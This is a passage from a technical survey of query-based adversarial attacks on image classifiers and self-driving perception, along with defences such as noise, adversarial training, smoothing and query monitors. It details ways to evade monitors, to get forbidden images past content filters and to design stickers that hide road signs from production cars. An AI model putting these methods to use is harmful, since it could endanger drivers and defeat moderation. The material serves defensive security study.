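| Bandit-TD | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

The larger noise reduced the average success rate of the decision-based attacks from 87% to 8% and that of the score-based attacks from 89% to 12%. The smaller noise reduced them to 17% and 42%, respectively. The attackers did not try to adapt to the noise, but under the same conditions the decision-based attacks did worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2018 argument.

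Sign-OPT, for example, uses single queries to detect tiny differences in distance, so even a little noise can reverse the answer. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 changed the label for 2.1% of unaltered pictures, but for 19% to 39% of the queries in the four decision-based attacks they ran.

#### A linear example

If a model's decision boundary is flat and a picture lies $m$ standard deviations of the noise away from it, the noise flips the label with probability $\Phi(-m)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker can send the same picture several times and take the majority answer. The last column gives the number of repeats needed for that majority to be right 95% of the time.

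| Distance from the boundary | Chance of a flipped label | Repeats for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 46% | About 425 |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | About 42,500 |

An honest customer whose picture lies three standard deviations of the noise from the decision boundary gets the wrong answer about once in 740 calls. An attacker's probe only 0.1 standard deviations away gets an almost random answer, so the attacker has to repeat it many times. Close to the boundary, the number of repeats is about $4.25/m^2$, where $m$ is the distance in standard deviations, so halving the distance quadruples the repeats. A binary search roughly halves the distance at every step, so its last few steps need by far the most repeats.

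Real photographs are often much further than three standard deviations of the noise from the model's decision boundary. The Boundary Attack's median change on ResNet-50 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.12, or 12 standard deviations for noise of 0.01 per pixel value. This helps explain why the noise rarely affects honest users. The noise makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. An attacker with an L2 budget of 5 can move 500 standard deviations from the original, which is far enough to reach a picture that fools the model almost every time.

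#### Who pays?

At Clarifai's price, 425 repeats raise the cost of a probe from a third of a cent to $1.36. The noise mostly burdens the attacker, but it also makes the service less accurate for honest customers. In tests by Byun and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 75.5% with noise of 0.01, and to 73.9% with noise of 0.02. At a million pictures a day, the smaller drop would mean about 6,600 more wrong answers daily. Customers may also get different answers when they resubmit the same borderline picture, which is awkward for a moderation service that has to justify its decisions.

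Random answers can even help an attacker who needs to get past a filter only once. If a forbidden picture lies one standard deviation inside the blocked region, it gets through on 16% of uploads. An attacker who keeps uploading the same file will succeed after about six attempts on average, without any search. At three standard deviations, it would take about 740 attempts.

#### Attackers who expect the noise

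An attacker's obvious response to noise is to repeat each query and take a vote. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 1. Within 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of pictures without any defence and 22.7% against noise of 0.01. At that limit, voting over five repeats lowered success against the noise to 18.2%, because the attacker could test only a fifth as many different pictures.

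They conclude that voting has limited value when queries are scarce. With 200,000 queries, though, voting over 20 repeats raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%. At Clarifai's price, that many queries cost $640 per picture.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause dealt with noise less crudely than by voting. They redesigned the two stages of HopSkipJump that noise disrupts. Their attacker replaces the binary search with a statistical estimate of how the probability of each answer changes along the line to the original picture. It sends each query where it expects to learn the most, so one wrong label no longer ruins the search. It then uses the estimated noise level to decide how many probes to use to estimate the normal to the decision boundary.

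This second stage tolerates wrong labels fairly well, since each one only weakens an average. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels flip at random, the attacker needs $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many probes for an equally good estimate, which is 23% more at a flip rate of 5% and 56% more at 10%. On MNIST, flipping 5% of labels almost quadrupled HopSkipJump's median change, while the redesigned attack's median change didn't grow.

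Noise added to the picture is more troublesome, because it flips the labels of small probes much more often than those of large ones. For a flat boundary, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value and the probes have standard deviation $\rho$, an attacker who starts on the boundary needs

$$1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\rho}\right)^2$$

times as many probes as without noise. On a CIFAR-10 picture, at an L2 distance of 1 from the original, HopSkipJump's usual probes change each pixel value by only about 0.000006. Noise of 0.01 is 1,700 times as large, so the attacker would need almost three million times as many probes. The redesigned attack uses probes of about 0.01 per pixel value at the same distance. The ratio is then 1, and the attacker needs only twice as many.

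Byun and colleagues had warned that larger probes would make the gradient estimate less accurate, because a real boundary is curved. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause tested this on models without noise and found that HopSkipJump worked about as well with probes several orders of magnitude larger than usual. Much of the protection in the earlier tests may therefore have come from the probe size, which the attacker can change.

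*PopSkipJump* tests three types of random defence: Gaussian noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The attack found changes about as small as HopSkipJump had found on the same models without randomness, and the paper concludes that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness". That conclusion covers the size of the change, not the number of queries. At high noise levels an attack could take a million queries, which would cost about $3,200 per picture on a commercial service. The researchers also used the models' hidden probabilities to locate the exact boundary point when measuring each result. A real attacker would need extra queries to find that point.

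#### Scores are noisy as well

Score-based attackers face the same trade-off. Qin, Fan and colleagues proved in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) that the guaranteed speed of a score-based search depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's steps. In the linear example, an attacker who compares pairs of noisy scores needs $1 + 2(\sigma/\rho)^2$ times as many comparisons, which is close to the factor for an attacker who uses labels.

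They also let the attackers adjust step sizes and average repeated answers. Noise of 0.02 lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet model from 74.9% to 73.0%. The table shows how often three score-based attacks still failed after 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failures without noise | Failures with noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| NES, which estimates gradients | 0% | 24.5% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 10.1% |

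The noise defeated many SimBA attempts, but the Square Attack still succeeded on about nine in ten pictures. A provider can't choose which attack it faces, so the last row matters most. Random noise slows both kinds of attacker, and both can recover much of the loss by taking larger steps and making more queries.

#### Fixing the noise for each picture

A provider could instead compute the noise from a secret key and the contents of the picture, so the same file always gets the same noise. Honest customers would get consistent answers, and an attacker would gain nothing by uploading a blocked file again or by voting over identical copies.

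The attacker can get around this by changing one pixel by one brightness level. The picture is practically the same to the model, but the provider's formula produces completely different noise. A photograph has more than enough pixels for the attacker to make 425 near-copies this way and take the majority answer, so voting takes the same number of queries as before.

The provider could close this gap by computing the noise from a coarse version of the picture, which near-copies would share. But those near-copies would then all get the same noise, so their answers would no longer be random. The noise would only shift the boundary slightly, and an attacker whose probes stay among the near-copies could follow the shifted boundary with ordinary HopSkipJump.

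## Which defences remain when the attacker needs only decisions?

A decision-based attacker needs a decision boundary near the original picture and the ability to send many queries. A provider can train or operate the model so that the boundary lies further away, or it can look for the pattern of an attacker's queries.

### Training on the worst case

*Adversarial training* moves the boundary by training the model on altered pictures. Its objective is

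$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer for $x+d$ moves away from the right label $y$. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change within the budget $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum gives the weights for which this loss, averaged over the training pictures, is smallest. In practice, the provider runs a white-box attack on each batch of training pictures, updates the weights using the altered versions, and repeats.

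The two-pixel filter from Section 3 blocks a picture when $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$ is below 5. With an L-infinity budget of 4, the most damaging change is (4, 4), which raises the sum to 5.6 and gets the picture through. Training would adjust the filter until it blocked that version too. Every attacker would then need a larger change to reach the boundary, whether they use labels, scores or gradients.

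Adversarial training needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training if the white-box attack takes ten gradient steps per picture. It also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sign classifier can rely on a sign's outline, which gives the right answer for 90% of pictures, or on a faint texture, which gives it for 95%. A change of two brightness levels can reverse the texture. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the texture, but adversarial training with a budget of four levels can't, because the attack can always reverse it. Accuracy therefore falls to 90%. On the CIFAR-10 network in Section 5, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points.

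*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes tests on adversarially trained versions of WideResNet, another image classifier. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within 1,000 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| RayS (2020) | 20.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA (2024) | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack (2026), better of two versions | 22.5% | 50.5% |

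The paper's table gives no perturbation budget for these results, so they can't be compared directly with DPAttack's 97.5% on an undefended ResNet-50, which had the same query limit and a budget of 0.05. The budget matters because adversarial training prepares a model only for perturbations up to the size used in training.

Comparing the attacks with each other is safer, assuming they all had the same budget. After six years of research, DPAttack beat RayS by two percentage points on CIFAR-10, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 pictures. A better search helps little if few adversarial examples exist nearby.

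On ImageNet, though, the attack still succeeded on about half of the pictures, and the median successful attack took only 73 queries. An attacker who gives up on each picture after 1,000 queries would need about 1,120 queries per success, counting the failures. At Clarifai's price that costs $3.60, which would deter few people with a reason to attack.

### A guarantee from a majority vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a defence that comes with a proof, whereas adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. The provider makes many copies of a picture, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on every copy and returns the most common label. Unlike the single noisy copies in Section 5, a vote over many copies lets the provider calculate how much the picture must be altered before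 the label can change.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise for each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

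The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, because no other boundary makes the winner's share fall faster. Moving the picture a distance $r$ towards this boundary reduces the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 74% at a distance of 0.32 and to 50% at 0.64, where the vote is tied.

The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, even if the attacker has the full model. It means only that the answer stays the same, so if the vote is wrong for the original picture, it will also be wrong for the altered one.

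The radius is also small. An L2 distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, changes each value by less than half a brightness level. A DPAttack change of 0.05 per value has an L2 norm about 30 times as large, so the proof does not cover it.

A provider could try to enlarge the radius by adding more noise, but $\sigma = 0.5$ is already half the brightness range. The model must learn to classify very noisy images, which usually makes it less accurate and lowers $p_A$.

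The radius grows slowly with the number of copies because the provider has to estimate $p_A$ from the votes. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the provider can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to 1.91, so running the model 100 times as often makes the radius only about one and a half times as large.

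### Watching for similar queries

HopSkipJump's 100 first-round probes all look the same to a person, and its binary search produces mixtures of the same two pictures. Few ordinary customers send such similar images, so query monitoring can spot an attack without examining the labels or scores that the provider returns.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a monitor on this idea. It handles each query in four steps:

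1. Round the brightness values coarsely. With steps of 50, every value from 100 to 149 becomes the same number, so most slight changes disappear.
2. Slide a window along the list of values, and convert the contents of each window into a short string with a one-way hash. Identical windows give identical strings, but nobody can work backwards from a string to the pixels.
3. Keep a small selection of the strings as the picture's fingerprint.
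4. Look up each string in a table of past fingerprints, and raise an alarm if too many match those of one earlier picture.

The ImageNet settings in the DPAttack tests are windows of 50 values and a threshold of 25 matches. The average lookup time doesn't depend on how many fingerprints are in the table, so the monitor can handle millions of queries.

Li and colleagues tested the monitor on five attacks, some of which use the model's scores and some only its labels. Most triggered an alarm within two to six queries. The Boundary Attack lasted longer, but was still detected in fewer than 40 queries on average. For every other attack, the monitor detected more than 90% of the queries.

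The share of attack queries a detector recognises matters if attackers continue after an alarm. When the detector Blacklight rejected every query it recognised, no attack succeeded. An earlier detector, which cleared its memory after each alarm, recognised fewer than 2% of the queries, and persistent attackers succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

A hypothetical attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query would be far more efficient, but would still have to submit some similar pictures. Blacklight detected 81% of such attacks when they imitated one standard white-box method and all of them when they imitated another.

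In the DPAttack paper, a different team tested Blacklight on a vision transformer with a limit of 100 queries. Blacklight flagged six earlier attack variants in 95% to 100% of runs. The first alarm came after two queries for ADBA and after five to 11 for the others. The fixed-size version of DPAttack triggered an alarm in 78% of runs and fooled the model in the other 22%, using 11 queries on average. An attack this short can finish before Blacklight has received enough queries to detect it. Later attacks, including a modified DPAttack, have evaded Blacklight in published tests.

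#### False alarms, storage and extra accounts

Honest customers can also send similar pictures. A shop may photograph a hundred products against the same background, and a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames. A monitor that compares everyone's queries may also raise an alarm when many people upload the same popular picture.

The fingerprints take little space. One made of 50 strings of 32 bytes each (invented figures) would occupy 1,600 bytes, about 1% of the size of an uncompressed photograph with 150,528 values. A service that receives a million pictures a day would need to store another 1.6 gigabytes each day.

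Li and colleagues expect the provider to clear this store every day or two. Clearing it less often slows down a persistent attacker, but it takes more space and makes harmless pictures more likely to match. If the provider clears the store daily and the alarm goes off at the sixth similar picture, an attacker can send five a day unnoticed. An attack of 1,000 queries would then take about 200 days, but one of 20 queries would take only four, so the recent drop in query counts weakens this defence as well.

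An attacker with extra accounts can defeat a monitor that checks each customer separately. Li and colleagues assume that attackers own many accounts and internet addresses, so their defence, Blacklight, compares each query with queries from all accounts. For the same reason, it rejects suspicious queries instead of relying on account bans.

### Using scores that the provider keeps to itself

A provider that returns only labels still has access to the model's confidence scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, from June 2026, uses these scores to distinguish attacks from harmless sequences of similar images.

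The detector first groups similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but with a lower threshold for suspicion and with secret random choices in the comparison. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the detector tracks the model's score for the first picture's label through the group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, whereas the scores of similar but harmless pictures should fluctuate without a trend.

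The detector measures the drift with the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat{\rho}_k^{\,2}}{n-k}.$$

$n$ is the number of scores, $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. With 15 scores and $h = 1$, a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring scores gives a $Q$ of 8.9. The probability of a value at least that high in unrelated scores is about 0.003. A correlation of 0.2 gives a $Q$ of 0.7 and a probability of about 0.39. The detector raises an alarm when the probability falls below 0.025.

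In one experiment, the researchers gave the detectors 100 sequences of each of four types, with 50 pictures per sequence. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences each detector flagged. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings the researchers chose for the best overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
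| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight could avoid false alarms only by missing more than half of the attacks, while the new detector made no mistakes. In a harder experiment, the researchers hid attack queries among thousands of harmless pictures. The new detector found nearly all of them, with false-alarm rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for default Blacklight.

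The paper defines the false-alarm rate both as the share of harmless queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. The first definition probably applies, because under the second the detection rate and the false-alarm rate would have to add up to 1, and they don't.

Blacklight's false-alarm rates also depend on the choice of test pictures. Camera stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 harmless pictures and caused most of the false alarms. A service that rarely receives near-duplicates like these would get far fewer false alarms.

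Even a false-positive rate of 0.06 can be too high for a large service. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, 100 of which belong to attacks. A detector that caught all 100 would also flag about 60,000 harmless queries. Customers might tolerate having flagged accounts slowed down, but the provider could not ban those accounts automatically.

The detector needs little memory or computing power. It used at most about 25 megabytes of memory and processed roughly 30,000 ImageNet queries in 2.5 minutes without a graphics processor, or about five milliseconds per query. It limits its memory use by dropping old queries and groups, so a busy service would need more memory to keep them for as long.

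The detector's main weakness may be delay. On ImageNet, it needed an average of 45 queries to detect an attack, while DPAttack's median on the commercial services was 21 to 23 queries. The researchers tested five attacks, but not DPAttack. They also tried an attack that adapts to such detectors, and it never succeeded within 50,000 queries. That test used only 20 pictures from each collection, and the detector's own developers ran it.

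### When some answers raise an alarm

On a content filter, a blocked upload can count as an alarm in itself. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query *flagged* if the filter places the picture in a forbidden class, and write the attacker's total cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Every query costs $c_0$, for example in fees or time. A flagged query also costs $c_{\text{flagged}}$, because it brings the attacker closer to suspension. An attacker therefore has two budgets, one for all queries and one for flagged queries, and a method that uses little of one may use much of the other.

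Debenedetti and colleagues measured both on ResNet-50, treating each picture's original class as the forbidden one. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach an L2 distance of 10 or an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
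| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 |

In each attack, about half or more of the queries are flagged, because probes around a flat boundary fall on either side about equally often. According to the Meta policy that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, an account can't post for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven violations per account, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would use up 137 accounts for a single picture.

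#### Exchanging one budget for the other

An attacker can have fewer queries flagged by approaching the boundary from the allowed side. Suppose the boundary is somewhere among 1,000 equally spaced points between an allowed picture and a blocked one. Binary search finds it in about ten queries, about five of them flagged. Moving one point at a time from the allowed end produces only one flagged query, but may take hundreds of allowed ones.

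Debenedetti and colleagues adapted several attacks in this way and tried RayS on a commercial detector of nudity and sexual content. The original attack needed 225 queries to reach a median L-infinity distance of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The adapted attack needed 311 queries, and the detector flagged 79. At seven violations per account, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures' content was still clear.

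Replacing flagged queries with allowed ones is much less favourable to the attacker in L2 attacks. An adapted HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries on ResNet-50 from 953 to about 610 but needed around 1.1 million allowed ones. The attacker would gain only if a flagged query were over 3,300 times as damaging to them as an allowed one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate this ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, based on the published rules of Facebook and X, so the method might or might not benefit the attacker.

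*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) points out that a million allowed queries also use up an attacker's resources. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day. If the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, a million allowed posts take about 400 accounts, while 100 flagged posts take about ten.

The attacks are designed to work however much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one. When the two are equally bad, the attacker uses ordinary binary search. The worse flagged queries are, the further the attacker stays on the allowed side, both when searching along a line and when choosing probes.

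Penalties for flagged queries can hold back even an attacker who adapts to them. In one test, each flagged query counted as 1,000 allowed ones, and the attacker was limited to the equivalent of 250,000 allowed queries, or at most 250 flagged ones. Adapting HopSkipJump to this penalty improved its median L2 distance from 23.7 to 12.3 on one ImageNet model and from 22.5 to 10.7 on another. Both results are still above 10, the distance the ordinary attack reaches in 1,752 queries when all queries count equally.

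They also work well alongside a similarity monitor like Blacklight. Attackers who avoid flagged queries usually send more queries in total, and most of these resemble one another. Debenedetti and colleagues left similarity monitors out of their cost model, but such a monitor would easily detect an attack that sends a million near-identical pictures.

Neither defence stops a pure transfer attack. Penalties also work only where some answers are grounds for a penalty, and a general labelling service has no reason to suspend a customer whose picture it labels "tabby cat".

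### What a vehicle maker can use

Adversarial training suits a vehicle best, because the manufacturer does the extra work before the sale and the finished model runs just as fast in the car. The manufacturer has to weigh the protection against more frequent misreadings of ordinary signs, which would affect every driver. The training must also cover the kind of change the attacker makes. A model trained on faint changes to every pixel hasn't learned to ignore a sticker, so the manufacturer would have to take the inner maximum over sticker-like changes as well.

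Certified smoothing is poorly suited to intelligent vehicles. At 30 frames a second, voting over 1,000 noisy copies of each frame requires 30,000 classifier runs a second. The certified L2 radius would also be too small to cover most stickers. A sticker that changes a patch of 50 by 50 colour pixels by half the brightness range has an L2 norm of about 43, far outside a radius of 0.64.

A similarity monitor would have trouble with ordinary driving because a car's camera records a stream of nearly identical frames. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 96 of the 100 sequences of successive camera stills. The June 2026 detector flagged none, but its test for drifting scores could flag normal driving as an attack, since the classifier's score will often rise steadily as the car approaches a sign and the sign fills more of the picture.

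An alarm would also achieve little, since the manufacturer cannot see queries to an offline unit and has no account to suspend. A false alarm that made a car stop using its camera could endanger people.

Unequal query costs don't help much here. None of the speed limits a car can read is a forbidden answer, so driving past an altered sign takes the attacker the same effort whether the car reads it correctly or not. The manufacturer can make all queries harder, for example by designing the camera unit to work only in the car it was made for. An attacker would then have to defeat that lock before running thousands of tests on a workbench.

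## How well do such attacks work on driving systems?

Researchers have attacked driving systems entirely in software, with printed signs shown to research models, and on production cars. The software and printed-sign experiments include decision-based attacks. The two largest sets of production-car results described here come from transfer attacks, so they don't measure how well an attack guided by the car's decisions would work.

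### A decision-based attack on predicted paths

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles will go, and trajectory prediction models do this from each vehicle's recent positions. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a decision-based attack on two such models, Trajectron++ and Grip++, using recorded traffic from the public nuScenes and Apolloscape datasets.

The recordings give a position every half second. With the nuScenes data, the model takes four past positions for each vehicle and predicts the next 12, which cover six seconds. The attacker slightly changes the past positions of one vehicle so that the model predicts it will turn, speed up or slow down when it is going straight.

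These models return coordinates instead of labels, so Li and colleagues had to construct a yes/no answer. They measure how far the predicted path lies from the true one in the direction the attacker wants:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (p_i - s_i)\cdot u_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted position at step $i$, $s_i$ is the true position, $u_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in the chosen direction, and $L$ is the number of steps. The answer is "yes" if $D$ exceeds 2 metres for a false turn or 3 metres for a false change of speed. If three predicted positions lay 1, 2 and 4 metres to the left of the true ones, $D$ would be about 2.3 metres, enough for a false left turn. City lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so a shift this large would make a vehicle in the middle of its lane appear to be crossing the line.

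The search works like the Boundary Attack, but it alters paths instead of pictures. The table shows the results with a limit of 1,000 queries. The last column comes from a separate version of the attack, designed to make the prediction wrong in any direction.

| Model | Traffic data | False manoeuvre: success | Average prediction error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 m, 8.27 m |
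| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 m, 4.68 m |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 m, 8.15 m |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 m, 4.23 m |
| Trajectron++ with a road map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 m, 4.05 m |

An attack counted as a success only if a real vehicle could have driven the altered path. Each test used 100 traffic scenes, so the differences among the first four success rates could be due to chance. The drop from 78% to 41% is too large to be due to chance, which suggests that a map of the road makes the model harder to mislead.

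Li and colleagues report that the changes to the paths were small, between 0.12 and 0.45 metres in the tests of prediction error. They call these figures mean squared errors, which would normally be in square metres. If 0.45 is a mean squared distance, the typical change in that case was about 0.67 metres.

They also report better results than two rival methods, including SimBA, the score-based attack from Section 4. But they used their own attack to decide how large a change the rivals could make, which may have favoured their attack.

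The main difficulty in applying this attack to a real car is getting the yes/no answer, because computing $D$ requires the predicted coordinates, which aren't visible outside the car. An attacker who had them could use $D$ itself as a score, so the attack is decision-based only because the researchers chose to discard that information.

An outsider might instead watch whether the car brakes, but braking also depends on how the car plans its route. In the experiment, every query replays the same scene with one path slightly changed. On a real road, the other vehicles would have moved on before the attacker could try again.

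### Stickers designed from labels

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that is closer to what a person could do to a road sign. It uses only a classifier's output labels to design stickers that make the classifier misclassify one sign as another.

A sticker must work from many distances and angles and in different light. Feng and colleagues therefore simulate 100 views of each candidate and measure the share that get the target label, which they call *transform-robustness*. This share is a substitute score, much like the one Ilyas and colleagues obtained by adding noise to copies of a picture, but here the attacker also wants robustness for its own sake.

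Feng and colleagues want the stickers to be small as well as reliable, so they look for the lowest value of

$$\lambda \|M\|_0 - \Pr_t\big[f(t(x + M\cdot d)) = y_{\text{target}}\big].$$

$M$ marks the pixels that the stickers cover, $\|M\|_0$ is the number of those pixels, $d$ is the change inside them, and $t$ is a randomly simulated view. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much robustness the attacker will give up for a smaller sticker. The search has four steps:

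1. Cover the original sign with a picture of the target sign.
2. Remove one small square of the cover at a time, measure how much the robustness falls, and put the square back. This ranks the squares by importance.
3. Cut away the least important squares. A binary search first removes many at once while robustness stays at 85% or more. The attacker then tries the remaining squares individually, with a minimum robustness of 65%.
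4. Adjust the colours of what is left. The attacker makes random changes, measures the robustness again, and uses the differences to estimate which way to change the colours.

Each measurement of robustness takes 100 queries. Removing one small square would rarely change a simple label, but it might reduce the number of successful views from 90 to 84, so the attacker learns that the square matters.

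#### The number of queries

Feng and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign and was trained mostly on German ones. They tried to make it mistake each kind for every other kind, which gave 1,806 combinations. On average, a finished design received the target label in 77.8% of simulated views, covered 16.6% of the image and took 126,000 queries to produce.

They had also tried OPT, the method from Section 3 that measures distances to the decision boundary. On a smaller set of 90 pairs, ordinary OPT averaged about 920,000 queries, and its successful designs worked in only 1.5% of simulated views. A version that required success in at least 80% of views took nearly two million queries and changed more than half of the image.

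An attacker who accepts less reliable stickers needs far fewer queries. Removing the squares in random order, instead of ranking them first, halved the average number of queries to 62,100 and lowered robustness only to 76.4%. Also using a single simulated view per measurement reduced the average to 572 queries, but the stickers then worked in 19.9% of views on average, and for about 8% of the pairs they didn't work in any.

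#### Tests with a real stop sign

Feng and colleagues then printed two sets of stickers for a real stop sign 30 inches across. One set was meant to make the classifier label it a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and the other a pedestrian sign. They photographed each version from 14 positions, 5 to 40 feet away, outdoors, indoors with the lights on, and indoors with the lights off. The classifier classified the first version as a speed limit sign in 201 of 210 photographs, and the results for the pedestrian sign work out to 198 of 210.

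They also filmed the signs from a moving car on private land and checked every tenth frame. The speed-limit stickers worked in 97.5% of 40 frames and the pedestrian stickers in 82.1% of 39.

These are strong results against a research classifier, but the two designs took an average of 131,000 queries, all of them in software, and only the finished stickers were physical. A separate detector found the sign in each picture, and the researchers cropped some distant frames by hand when it failed. The attack therefore didn't have to fool a complete system that finds the sign, reads it and decides what to display.

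### Four production cars

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera read it as 85 mph. Two academic attacks, published in 2022 and 2024, were each tried only once on a single production model. The 2024 test used a Tesla, and the 2022 paper didn't name its vehicle.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't reveal which is which.

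Wang and colleagues tested *hiding attacks*, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a sign at all. C1 could recognise stop signs, C3 and C4 could recognise speed limits, and C2 could recognise both, which gave five functions to attack. They built three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, against each of two substitute models, and the resulting six versions gave 30 combinations of attack and function.

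The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car approached a stop sign or 25 mph sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for every combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success on other research models, in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
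|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack worked on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations and had no effect in the other 28. Both successes involved C2's recognition of stop signs, and that car read the 25 mph signs correctly throughout.

Attacks' success rates on research models poorly predicted whether they would work on cars. FTE had by far the highest success rate in its original paper and had fooled a production car in its developers' tests, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate but produced one of the two successes on these cars.

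#### How far the results can be generalised

Three runs are too few to establish how reliable an attack is. An attack that works on 40% of runs would succeed in all three about 6% of the time, and one that works on half would fail in all three about 12% of the time. A few of the 28 failures could therefore involve attacks that sometimes work, though probably not most of them.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure seems too high because it counts five brands, including one they didn't test and added only to hide which four they did. By their own sales figures, the four tested brands account for about 19% to 30%, depending on which brand was untested. The estimate also assumes that every model of a brand has the same system.

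The study used ready-made transfer attacks, whereas a decision-based attacker would change the stickers in response to what the cars displayed. Trying several ready-made designs is itself a very simple search. With the six stop-sign designs, an attacker would have found one that fooled C2 within five tries. On C1, all six would have failed, and the attacker would have learned nothing about how to improve them.

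### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of the cars kept a sign in memory after it was out of view. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory on every run, while C1 never did.

They call this *spatial memorisation* because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

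Memory makes hiding a sign harder. The stickers must work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. A false sign has the opposite advantage, since it only has to work once. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

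The table gives the results for ten moments.

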